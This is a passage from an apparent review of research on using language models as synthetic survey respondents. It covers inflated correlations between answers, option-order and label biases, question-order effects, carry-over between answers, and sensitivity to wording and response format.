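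The participation ratio summarises this for many questions at once. It starts from the table of correlations between every pair of questions. The eigenvalues of that table, written λ, measure how much of the variation runs along each of its independent patterns, and they add up to the number of questions. The ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

With four unrelated questions, the eigenvalues are all 1, and the ratio is 4²/4 = 4. If the answers are strongly correlated, the eigenvalues might be 3, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the ratio is 16/9.375, or about 1.7. The four questions then provide less separate information than two unrelated questions would.

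For Suchecki and Florès's 15 questions, the ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Under the formula, these ratios correspond to a typical correlation between two questions (the root mean square) of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models. Random error in people's answers weakens correlations and so raises the human ratio. But even if only 70% of the variance in people's answers to each question were reliable, correcting for the error would lower the human ratio to about 7, still well above the models'.

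A larger comparison supports this. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The personas' attitudes were substantially more tightly linked to one another than the public's. Controlling for the persona's traits weakened these links far more for the models than for people, which suggests that demographics produce much of the excess. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and lacked secondary ones, so a simulated American public would have a left and a right but few people who favour, say, both gun control and strict limits on abortion.

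Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely are ideologically consistent. Bang and colleagues found more consistency in simulated publics. Across three models and three US surveys, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The newest commercial model they tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have encouraged consistency, but Suchecki and Florès found overly tight links even with separate calls.

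*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole sets of answers, measuring how far each real respondent was from the most similar synthetic one across two US surveys and six models. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the overall human percentages. When the models' totals were adjusted to match the human ones, they beat that program but not a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that also reproduces the correlations between questions. Both the program and the copula had the advantage of being fitted to human answers. Still, a synthetic sample that can't beat independent draws contains few respondents who resemble real people, even if its totals are accurate.

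### Why the variety disappears

Some of the loss happens when the model has to give a single answer, because an option that isn't the likeliest for any persona is never chosen. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), two of five models produced no respondents who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of people had. When models had to give a single answer, 100 of 206 answer options showed no variation between respondents. When the study recorded probabilities instead, every option varied. This only partly solves the problem, because the probabilities were substantially less accurate on one set of questions.

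This may partly explain why Pew's twins were nearly unanimous. Drawing answers at random should prevent such uniformity, but instruction-tuned models often put too much probability on one answer for that to help. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put the same question to the same persona 50 times. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. In a simpler test, they told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, although it described the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the percentages.

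The model therefore often contains the information even when its simulated respondents don't reflect it. The same may be true of the links between opinions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations among individual human attitudes, including those on dissimilar topics.

Jang and colleagues have the best evidence that assistant training makes models worse at random drawing. They asked models to reproduce five artificial distributions, such as a fair coin, and measured the total variation distance from the target. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers publish every stage of training, the distance grew at each stage after the base model, from 0.236 to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. A Qwen model given extra training on text and code without instructions did not get worse in this way. The researchers also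 gradually added the instruction-tuning changes to a base model's parameters, and the error rose as they did so. This comes close to showing that instruction tuning causes the increase, but only for artificial targets, not for surveys. The base models weren't good at the task either, and failed on both of the more complicated five-option targets.

For surveys, the evidence comes from comparing finished models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of open models, each a base model and its assistant version. Each model answered 59 Pew questions about the economy in free text, both as a member of each of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants, and with no group given. A separate model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. The average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, measured in steps of the answer scale, was 0.42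 to 0.46 for the base models and 0.57 to 0.70 for the assistants. The assistants made the differences between groups roughly twice as large as they are among people, while the base models made them about 70% as large.

That doubling looks a lot like over-determination, and it strengthens the case for base models made in the work on backstories. It doesn't show how the training causes the effect. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant answers as a single helpful character imitating a Democrat, so everyone it plays has some of the assistant's traits. They also point out a simpler possibility, that the training just makes outputs less random. Less randomness would account for identical answers, but I don't think it would be enough to explain why group differences double. The most capable models have no published base versions, so no one can run the same comparison on them.

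Assistant training might also explain why synthetic respondents lean towards respectable answers, such as being interested in politics. Suchecki and Florès consider this plausible but say their design can't establish it, since they didn't test a base model. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) instead found strong bias and low variance on each topic, with the bias changing at random from one topic to the next. They argue that critics who worry about social bias are right to be wary, but probably for the wrong reasons. A researcher could correct for a model that always answered like a young liberal, but correcting a random error on each topic requires human answers on that topic. Suchecki and Florès's two models erred in the same direction on 12 of 15 questions, which is more agreement than randomness would produce, but their answers still differed on a topic as basic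 as trust.

Correlations between synthetic answers rise when the model loses the individual part of people's answers but keeps the predictable part. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) offers a different explanation. It tested models on questionnaires about work and found that the synthetic answers had about half the human spread and that the correlations between questions were too high. It argues that the narrow range inflates the correlations. That seems mistaken to me, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the spread, and halving every answer's distance from the average leaves it unchanged. Gemini's answers to six of Suchecki and Florès's questions varied more than people's, yet its participation ratio was still only 5.

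### Putting individual differences back

When personas lack stable individual differences, a researcher can try inventing some. Bang and colleagues give each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six broad values, and, on each issue, a lean to the left or right of people who share its general politics. Personas less interested in politics get more of these departures, as research on real voters would suggest. The program draws these traits at random and then keeps them fixed, so a Republican persona who is unusually liberal on climate stays that way. It also makes each persona's answers more repeatable and adjusts the totals to match published results for each party.

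On the 14-question survey used earlier to test backstories, Qwen's error in the correlations was 1.68 with this method, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people, and its answers were 95% as repeatable as people's. Some other methods had errors of 1.68 or lower, but their answers were at most 59% as repeatable as people's. When the researchers made those answers as repeatable as people's, the errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. At equal repeatability, this method had the lowest error for both open models on all three surveys, though it only partly helped GPT-6.1-Sol.

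The invented departures can make a crowd of synthetic respondents more realistic, but they can't make one respondent a better copy of a particular person because they don't correspond to any real person. Bang and colleagues' version also relies on human results for the same questions, broken down by party, to set the totals.

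## Answer order, option letters and earlier questions

A researcher who gives a synthetic respondent a multiple-choice question has to choose the order of the options, the letters or numbers that mark them, and the questions that come before it. Each of these choices can change the answer. A model may favour an option because of its place in the list, which researchers call position bias, or because of the letter or number beside it, which they call label bias. An answer the model has already given can also change its next one.

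Position and label are easy to confuse because the usual test changes both at once. When a researcher swaps two options but keeps the letters in alphabetical order, "yes" moves from first to second and also from A to B. It takes four layouts to tell the biases apart. These are invented results for a question about whether rents are too high:

| Layout | Letter of "yes" | Place of "yes" | Share answering "yes" |
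|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | A | First | 80% |
| B. No, A. Yes | A | Second | 70% |
| B. Yes, A. No | B | First | 50% |
| A. No, B. Yes | B | Second | 40% |

Here, labeling "yes" with A instead of B adds 30 points (an average of 75% compared with 45%), and listing it first adds 10 (65% compared with 55%). An ordinary swap covers only the top and bottom rows, so the two effects appear as a single effect of 40 points. To correct for it, the researcher averages the "yes" share over the two orders, which gives (80 + 40)/2 = 60%. The middle rows also average 60%, so when the two effects simply add up, the correction works even if the researcher doesn't know which bias caused the difference.

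### Forty-three models answer the census

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* how much of a model's answer these biases can account for. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance and income, and the prompts contained no persona. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

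They measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p log(p) / log(k)

Here p is the share of each option and k is the number of options. H is 1 when all options are equally common and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. Among Americans, the question about sex scores close to 1, while the question about having given birth in the past year scores much lower, since most people answer "no". Each base model's scores were similar across all the questions, as if their content hardly affected its answers.

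Even when the answer options were shuffled, every model gave too much probability to whichever option was labeled A. This bias was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many to test. The base models' entropy rose to about 1 on every question, regardless of model size. This means that once the effects of letter and position were cancelled out, these models had almost no preference for one answer over another. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

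In another experiment, on older base models, they shuffled letters and positions independently, as in the four layouts above. Both affected the answers to most questions, and the letter usually had the stronger effect. The researchers suspected that A stands out because it often begins English sentences. When they replaced B with I, which begins sentences even more often, small models began to favour I. When they used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew, so choosing neutral letters doesn't remove the need to vary the order.

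### What this does to claims about whose opinions models hold

Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' opinions matched those of older and widowed people poorly, and were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explain that a model that chooses evenly among the answer options looks most like whichever group is most evenly divided. This is a simpler explanation than one based on who writes the training text.

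Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time, while 55% of one group and 85% of another say "yes". The model's rate is 5 points from the first group's and 35 from the second's, even though the model has no opinion. It would be just as close to the first group's if 45% of that group said "yes".

Real groups' answers fit this account. On the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used, lower-income people had the most evenly spread answers of any income group, as did moderates among political groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. People over 65 had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, as did widowed people among marital groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship in international surveys covering about 60 countries. They also suggest that order and label biases may have produced an apparent shift in instruction-tuned models towards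 liberal, educated and wealthy people.

This weakens claims about a model's default opinions more than claims about synthetic respondents, because the census prompts had no personas. Suchecki and Florès found that newer models with detailed personas often have the opposite fault and follow the persona too closely. But the comparison with an even spread is still worth making. If a persona brings a model to within 0.2 of a group's answers and an even spread across the options is only 0.15 away, random guessing would match the group more closely.

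### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging over answer orders removes the tilt towards a letter or position, but it doesn't recover the answers that the tilt displaced. Suppose that on a yes/no question the option letter alone determines 40% of a model's answers and the persona determines the rest. If p is the share of "yes" among the answers the persona determines, the order-averaged share is 0.6p + 0.4 × 0.5. A group that should be at 80% comes out at 68%, while a group at 50% stays at 50%. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to 18, and the shrinkage can't be detected from the averaged results alone.

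Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. A model that is undecided in both orders averages 50% "yes", and so does a model that is certain of "yes" in one order and "no" in the other. Publishing only the average hides this difference, so it is better to report the result for each order as well.

There is also no single correct way to average a model's answers across option orders. If "yes" gets a probability of 99% as option A and 40% as option B, the plain average is 69.5%, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives 89%. Which average is closer to the unbiased answer depends on how the bias works inside the model, and the researcher usually doesn't know that.

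Five answer options can be arranged in 120 orders, but a scale from "very good" to "very bad" makes sense in only two, so both Pew and Moon et al. reverse it instead of shuffling it. Reversal balances the two ends of the scale, but the middle option stays in third place with the letter C. If a model tends to pick the middle of a list, averaging over the two directions doesn't remove that tendency. Rotating the options would put every answer in every position, but most of the rotated scales would look strange.

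Despite these limits, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy for researchers who use a model through a company's online service and so can't adjust its internal workings. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not eliminate the bias.

### Comparing models with people

Order affects people's answers too. They tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, according to survey research that *GYROval* cites. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), position in a randomly ordered list affected human participants more than it affected AI agents.

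If models had the same order effects as people, a researcher could give each synthetic respondent the layout its human counterpart saw, as Pew did with its digital twins, and the effects would match. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether models have the same effects in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2023). They gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of a survey question and an altered version, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Some alterations, such as a different order of options, are known to shift people's answers, while others, such as typing errors, are known not to.

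The models generally did not behave like people. Some shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and they also reacted to typing errors that people ignore. Training on human ratings of answers, a common step in making an assistant, made models less sensitive to changes that affect people and more sensitive to changes that don't. Giving models the same layout as the human survey therefore may not reproduce a human order effect, and it may add a different one.

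Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found an order effect that also occurs in people. They asked nine instruction-tuned models 62 World Values Survey questions without personas, altering the prompts in ten ways, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Every model favoured the last option in the list. In the most extreme case, moving an option to the end made the model choose it about 20 times as often. Larger models generally gave more consistent answers, but reversing the options and paraphrasing the question together affected every model.

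The study that found a preference for the last option and the one that found a preference for A changed different things. In the reversed example that Rupprecht and colleagues print, the list runs from "4-Not important at all" to "1-Very important", so each option keeps its number and only its position changes. In the main census experiment, the letters stayed in alphabetical order, so moving an option also changed its letter. Their findings about position still conflict, since the older base models tended to choose the first option when letters and positions varied separately. A researcher therefore can't apply one model's correction to another.

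### How much of this remains in newer models

Most of the models in those studies date from before 2025. Newer ones are far more consistent on questions with a right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in five languages, from ones with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The largest models showed much less position bias, and those that reason at length before answering showed almost none. In *Maya a1* (2026), gemma4-31b sorted 246 items into categories under every rotation of the options. Its answer changed on 0 to 2.4% of the items, depending on the task.

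Results like these probably understate the problem for surveys. Suppose the letter A adds 1 to the log odds of whatever option it labels. If a model knows the right answer and gives it a probability of 99%, the letter raises that only to 99.6%. But if a persona could plausibly go either way, an option at 50% rises to 73%. Surveys are usually meant for questions that divide the public, where these larger shifts are more likely.

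Recent models still show order bias on harder judgements. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often chose the sound design when the two were presented in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects, although it usually identified the flaw when it chose correctly.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is closer to a survey of values because it asks for policy choices that have no agreed answer. Its program shuffled five options before each run. In scenarios about escalation, Claude chose the option in position A in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This bias of about two points is small, similar to the sampling error of an ordinary poll. But an overall figure can hide larger effects if the model favours the first option on some questions and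 the last on others.

Long lists remain difficult. Given 160 options, most models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) concentrated their choices near the front of the list. They did the same when the numbering ran backwards, so the cause was an option's position rather than its number. Surveys that ask people to choose an occupation or country from a long list could have the same problem.

Models can also favour an answer because of the word itself. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that current models, including reasoning models, still had extreme preferences when judging whether an inference was valid, some for "yes" and others for "no". Shuffling the two options doesn't remove such a preference, because a model can favour the same word in either position.

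### The order of the questions

In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and both men did better when the question about Gore came first. Gallup asked half the respondents about Clinton first, and 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. It asked the other half about Gore first, and 57% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore.

Poll data also show a regularity that is much less obvious. The share of people who gave different answers about the two men, calling one honest and the other not, was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. This is an instance of the QQ equality (for "quantum question"), which holds that the total probability of giving different answers to two yes/no questions is the same in either order. For questions A and B:

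P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) when A comes first = P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) when B comes first

The equality holds closely across 72 human datasets, most of them national surveys. It follows from a theory of question order that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, but nothing about people's minds has to be quantum for it to hold. Pilsung Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a very ordinary process satisfies it too. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise consider the second question afresh. If a and b are the shares who say "yes" to each question when it comes first, the chance of two different answers is

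(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

which doesn't depend on the order. Let a be 50%, b 70% and r 20%. Asking A first lowers "yes" to B from 70% to 66%, and asking B first raises "yes" to A from 50% to 54%. In both orders, 40% of people give different answers.

Kang used the equality to audit a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. Kang gave the model the first question in a pair and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. Kang then inserted each possible answer into the conversation, followed it with the second question, and combined the probabilities into shares for all four pairs of answers. Kang repeated this with the questions reversed and, for the 13 pairs that used the letters A and B, ran both orders again with the letters exchanged.

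The equality failed on 13 of the 18 pairs. Kang warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because on 17 pairs the model's answers were saturated, meaning more than half of the measured probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll still left 7 of 8 pairs saturated.

Saturation can make the test meaningless even when the model passes. On one pair of questions, the model assigned a 39% probability to answering "yes" to both and 61% to answering "no" to both. With the questions reversed, it assigned 100% to answering "no" to both. This is a very large order effect, but the equality holds because the model assigned zero probability to two different answers in either order.

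Swapping the option letters could also reverse near-certain answers. On one pair, the difference between the two sides of the equality was −0.56 with one lettering and +0.92 with the other, so the average, +0.18, is far from both. On four of the 13 lettered pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the equality held.

The audit tested one model with four billion parameters, using a survey prompt that described a generic respondent. A thousand different personas might disagree even if each gave a near-certain answer. But the audit shows that researchers can't assume the probabilities from a single prompt represent a divided public. Before using them that way, researchers should count how many are close to 0 or 100%.

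### How one answer steers the next

In a survey run in series, like Moon and colleagues', earlier answers stay in the prompt. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how an earlier answer affects the next one in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The models answered as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. There were 3,600 pairs of questions, covering 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Both questions in a pair were about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding.

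For each pair, Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "yes" and once as "no". The two conversations were otherwise identical. The effect, called coupling, is the difference in the log odds of "yes" to the second question:

coupling = log odds(second "yes", after "yes") − log odds(second "yes", after "no")

Changing that one word moved the probability of the second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The effect shrank unevenly with model size, averaging 6 points in Llama-3.1-70B but 12 in Qwen2.5-72B.

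An earlier "yes" made a later "yes" more likely for 63 to 93% of pairs in the three base models, and for 12 to 100% in the instruction-tuned models. The 12% came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in Kang's audit, which is another reason not to generalise from that audit. When Armstrong replaced the survey instruction with one describing a helpful assistant, the same model's figure rose to 81%. Researchers often put a persona in this part of the prompt, so changing the persona might also change how earlier answers affect later ones. In the other five models for which Armstrong compared the two instructions, the internal components responsible for this effect stayed largely the same.

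Armstrong traced the effect to a direction in each model's internal activations, a pattern that the first answer sets and that affects later processing. Removing it left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removal isn't yet a remedy for surveys because it also changed how some models answered questions asked on their own, and it requires access to the model's internals.

### What carry-over means for a survey run in series

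Researchers want some carry-over between questions. Someone who considers chess a sport may well be more likely to call it demanding, and a synthetic respondent without access to its earlier answers would contradict itself. A person's answers are consistent because they come from the same experiences and beliefs. The problem is that the program may draw its first answer in a series almost at random, and that answer then becomes part of the persona for every later question.

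In a hypothetical example, 60% of a thousand identical personas say "yes" to a first question. On a second question, 65% of those who said "yes" say "yes" again, compared with 55% of the others. The answers now correlate at 0.1, even though the personas are identical. The typical correlation in Suchecki and Florès's human data was only about 0.2, so carry-over of ordinary strength could produce a sizeable part of a realistic-looking correlation. Carry-over can't be the only cause of the excess correlation in synthetic data, because the excess also appears when questions are asked in separate calls. Armstrong's pairs also concerned the same subject, and carry-over between unrelated questions may be weaker.

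Carry-over can also shift totals. If every persona answers the questions in the same order, some of the bias in answers to the first question may carry into later answers. Checking each question separately against human data won't reveal the cause. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that studies of models' values have generally treated answers as independent, and proposes a measure of whether a model's answers relate to each other as people's do.

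A series of questions can also reveal a questionnaire's purpose. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* gave models a personality test with either one or ten questions per prompt. When models saw ten at a time, their answers shifted towards traits that people consider desirable. The paper found a greater shift in the larger and newer models it tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3. A values questionnaire could have the same effect if several questions about honesty or fairness appear together.

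Asking the questions in sequence didn't make the census answers realistic either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had most of their models fill in the 25-question form 100,000 times each, with a summary of the earlier answers in the prompt. For every model, a standard classifier could tell these forms from real ones with more than 90% accuracy. On the election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used, accuracy was above 99%. Argyle and colleagues had predicted survey answers well in a different task, where they gave GPT-3 a real person's other answers and had it supply the missing one. When a model fills in the whole form itself, it bases later answers on its own earlier ones, including any mistakes.

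Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents carry-over but loses the consistency that the series was meant to provide. Varying the question order across personas keeps the series and stops an early question from affecting every persona in the same way, but each persona's later answers still depend on its earlier ones. To measure this dependence, a researcher can ask a second set of identical personas each question in a separate conversation and compare the correlations between answers.

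## Question wording, response format and prompt layout

Prompt sensitivity means that a synthetic respondent reacts to changes in the prompt that shouldn't matter. For example, its answers should stay about the same when a researcher replaces "How important is family in your life?" with "How much does family matter in your life?" The term doesn't cover the opposite fault, which is failing to react when rewording changes a question's meaning. If a researcher changes "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in a question about a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, the answers should change a great deal.

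### The same question in other words

In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) turned questions from the World Values Survey into sets of 6 to 20 paraphrases and measured the probability that a model gave to each answer option. The tests date from 2022 and used no personas. The models were LaMDA and PaLM, which Google has since retired. The probabilities could shift with the spelling of "organisation", with a negation, or with whether "God" was capitalised. The wording of the options mattered too. The models gave "somewhat important" a higher probability than "moderately important". Whatever the question, they sometimes gave almost no probability to options containing "rather", which is a problem because the survey's own scale includes "rather important".

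Averaging over paraphrases reduces the effect of any one wording, much as averaging over option orders reduces the effect of position. It can't remove a bias that all the wordings share, and the models favoured positive options such as "very important" on many questions. Johnson therefore estimated how much probability a model gave each option when the prompt contained no real question, and divided the option's probability on the real question by that baseline. For example, if a model gives "important" 60% and "unimportant" 40% on a question, but 75% and 25% with no question, dividing gives 0.8 and 1.6. These rescale to 33% and 67%, so "unimportant" becomes the majority answer.

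The correction roughly halved the probability PaLM gave to "very important" on the question about the importance of religion. According to one description in the thesis, the procedure also replaces the model's default preferences with the human survey's distribution. That would make the corrected answers look more human regardless of what the model contributed.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a paraphrase can change an overall result. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test places respondents on a left-right economic scale and a libertarian-authoritarian social scale. The models answered without personas. The researchers varied only the opening question, in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead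 of its "opinion".

GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the propositions. When the prompt told it to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Those two results are farther apart than the positions the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under one wording and disagreed with them under another, and a small Mistral model did the same on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". The temperature was zero, so the contradictions weren't due to random sampling. Both models stayed on the libertarian left under every wording, so the test could identify their general leaning but not their exact position.

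### When a few letters change the meaning

The opposite fault appears in Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Earlier work had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of those scenarios and altered each one slightly so that its meaning changed. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Here are four of the scenarios, with the average ratings before and after the change:

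| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a campaign to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its owner / key | 3.36 to −0.47 | 3.64 to 3.74 |
| Cuts the beard off a local elder to shame / shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats / rats in the neighborhood | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

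Altering the scenarios changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points across all 30, but changed GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by only 0.75. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings changed by 1.18 points and Centaur's by 1.25, about half as much as people's. Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones.

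Schröder and colleagues argue that a language model generalises to text that looks similar, even if its meaning is different. The GPT results fit this well, but the evidence on Llama and Centaur is weaker. Ratings of the original and altered scenarios correlated at 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, compared with 0.54 for people, but neither model's difference from people was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A second analysis did find that the changes to the scenarios affected both models differently from people.

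Some of the altered scenarios are also very odd (one has an elderly mosquito trying to get into an elevator), although the instructions warned both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake. People may have missed changes too, since they rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection as ethical, with an average of 1.76. All four models are old, and newer ones probably detect more of these changes.

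A new survey question often differs from a familiar one by only a few words. A model that has read many arguments about a familiar policy may answer a question about a modified version as if nothing had changed. A paraphrase test wouldn't detect this fault, and GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.99 between the two versions would look like excellent reliability. Researchers can check for it by testing both paraphrases and reversals of meaning. If each moves a model's average rating by 0.4 points, the model's answers depend on the phrasing as much as on the meaning.

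### Choosing an option or writing an answer

Survey prompts also specify the form of the answer. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test, ten of which had pressed the model to choose one of the four options. Without that pressure, all ten models they tested often failed to choose. Three of the four GPT versions never chose an option, and even the most compliant Mistral model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid answer, 63 argued both sides and only six were plain refusals. The test has no neutral option, so forcing a choice turns a balanced reply into agreement or disagreement.

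The wording used to force a choice also mattered. Röttger and colleagues tried plain instructions and then added threats, ending with "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt contained threats. The GPT-4 models almost never chose an option under any prompt. A persona should make such non-answers less common, because it gives the model someone else's opinion to express, but the model can still answer differently in free text than in multiple choice.

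Röttger and colleagues tested free text by asking GPT-3.5 and the small Mistral model to write a blog post, opinion piece or similar text on each proposition. The prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, and GPT-4 classified the results. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing when it chose from listed answers to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. Most of these changes moved the models' scores to the right on the economic scale and towards the libertarian end of the social scale. Because every change was from agreement to disagreement, the direction of these shifts depended partly on how the test words its propositions.

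Free text reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Across ten writing prompts, GPT-3.5's responses contradicted each other on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice test. The improvement may only reflect the models' tendency to disagree with propositions in writing, since a model that disagreed with everything would never contradict itself.

Large persona studies have still used forced choice, partly for practical reasons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses to the same test and argues that longer written answers would have required too much computing. It also cites earlier work in which models' political leanings had the same direction across questionnaires. This is a fair defence of forced choice for studying the direction of those leanings, but a survey has to estimate what share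 of people would agree, and a format that changes a third of the answers is too unreliable for that.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to 158 Pew survey questions about gender with the public's answers. They tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, again without personas. The models chose from fixed options, rated their agreement on a scale, or answered freely. The ranking of the models depended on the format. Mistral was closest to the public with fixed options and free text but farthest with rating scales, while Gemma showed the reverse.

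All three models' answers looked most human with rating scales, but the scoring method explains part of this. Merzlyakova and colleagues turned each answer option into a statement, had the model rate its agreement with each one, and rescaled the average ratings to add up to one. Suppose 70% of people choose option A, 20% B and 10% C. A model that always chooses A from fixed options would give A 100%, which is 30 points too high. If the same model rates its agreement with the three statements at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, rescaling gives 50%, 33% and 17%, and the error for A falls to 20 points. The rescaled result looks like a divided public even though the model gives the same ratings every time.

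### Scales, middle options and "don't know"

Numerical answers depend on which numbers the prompt allows. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated participants in a European survey of people over 50, mainly with Qwen3-14B. Two questions asked for the chances of living to a certain age and of working full-time after 63. The answers bunched around a few values when the prompt offered only steps of ten from 0 to 100. Allowing any number in that range spread the answers more smoothly and, according to the researchers, matched people's answers better. A difference between two published studies that ask for the same percentage could therefore come entirely from this choice.

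Johnson found that LaMDA and PaLM did not give stable probabilities across ten-point scales, so he merged the points into two categories, positive and negative, for both the models and the human respondents. This makes the comparison more stable, but it treats someone who thinks abortion is barely justifiable the same as someone who thinks it is always justifiable. Merzlyakova and colleagues varied the length of their rating scales and found that two-point scales gave different results from all the longer ones. Changing a scale's length affected the answers more than reversing its direction.

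Removing an option can also change how the model divides its answers among the rest. If hardly anyone chooses "not at all important", removing it should leave the ratio between the other options almost unchanged. In Johnson's illustration, a model gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important", a ratio of 12 to 1. After the removal, the figures are 75% and 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Ahnert and colleagues cite several studies in which leaving out the middle option affected both people's and models' answers, so a researcher can't safely drop it to make the output easier to process.

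Models may use the midpoint of a scale differently from people, who often choose it to express neutrality. When Merzlyakova and colleagues gave models short stories with too little information to answer a question about a man and a woman, the models tended to lean one way or the other. These leanings cancelled out on average, so the mean was near the middle of the scale even though many answers were one-sided.

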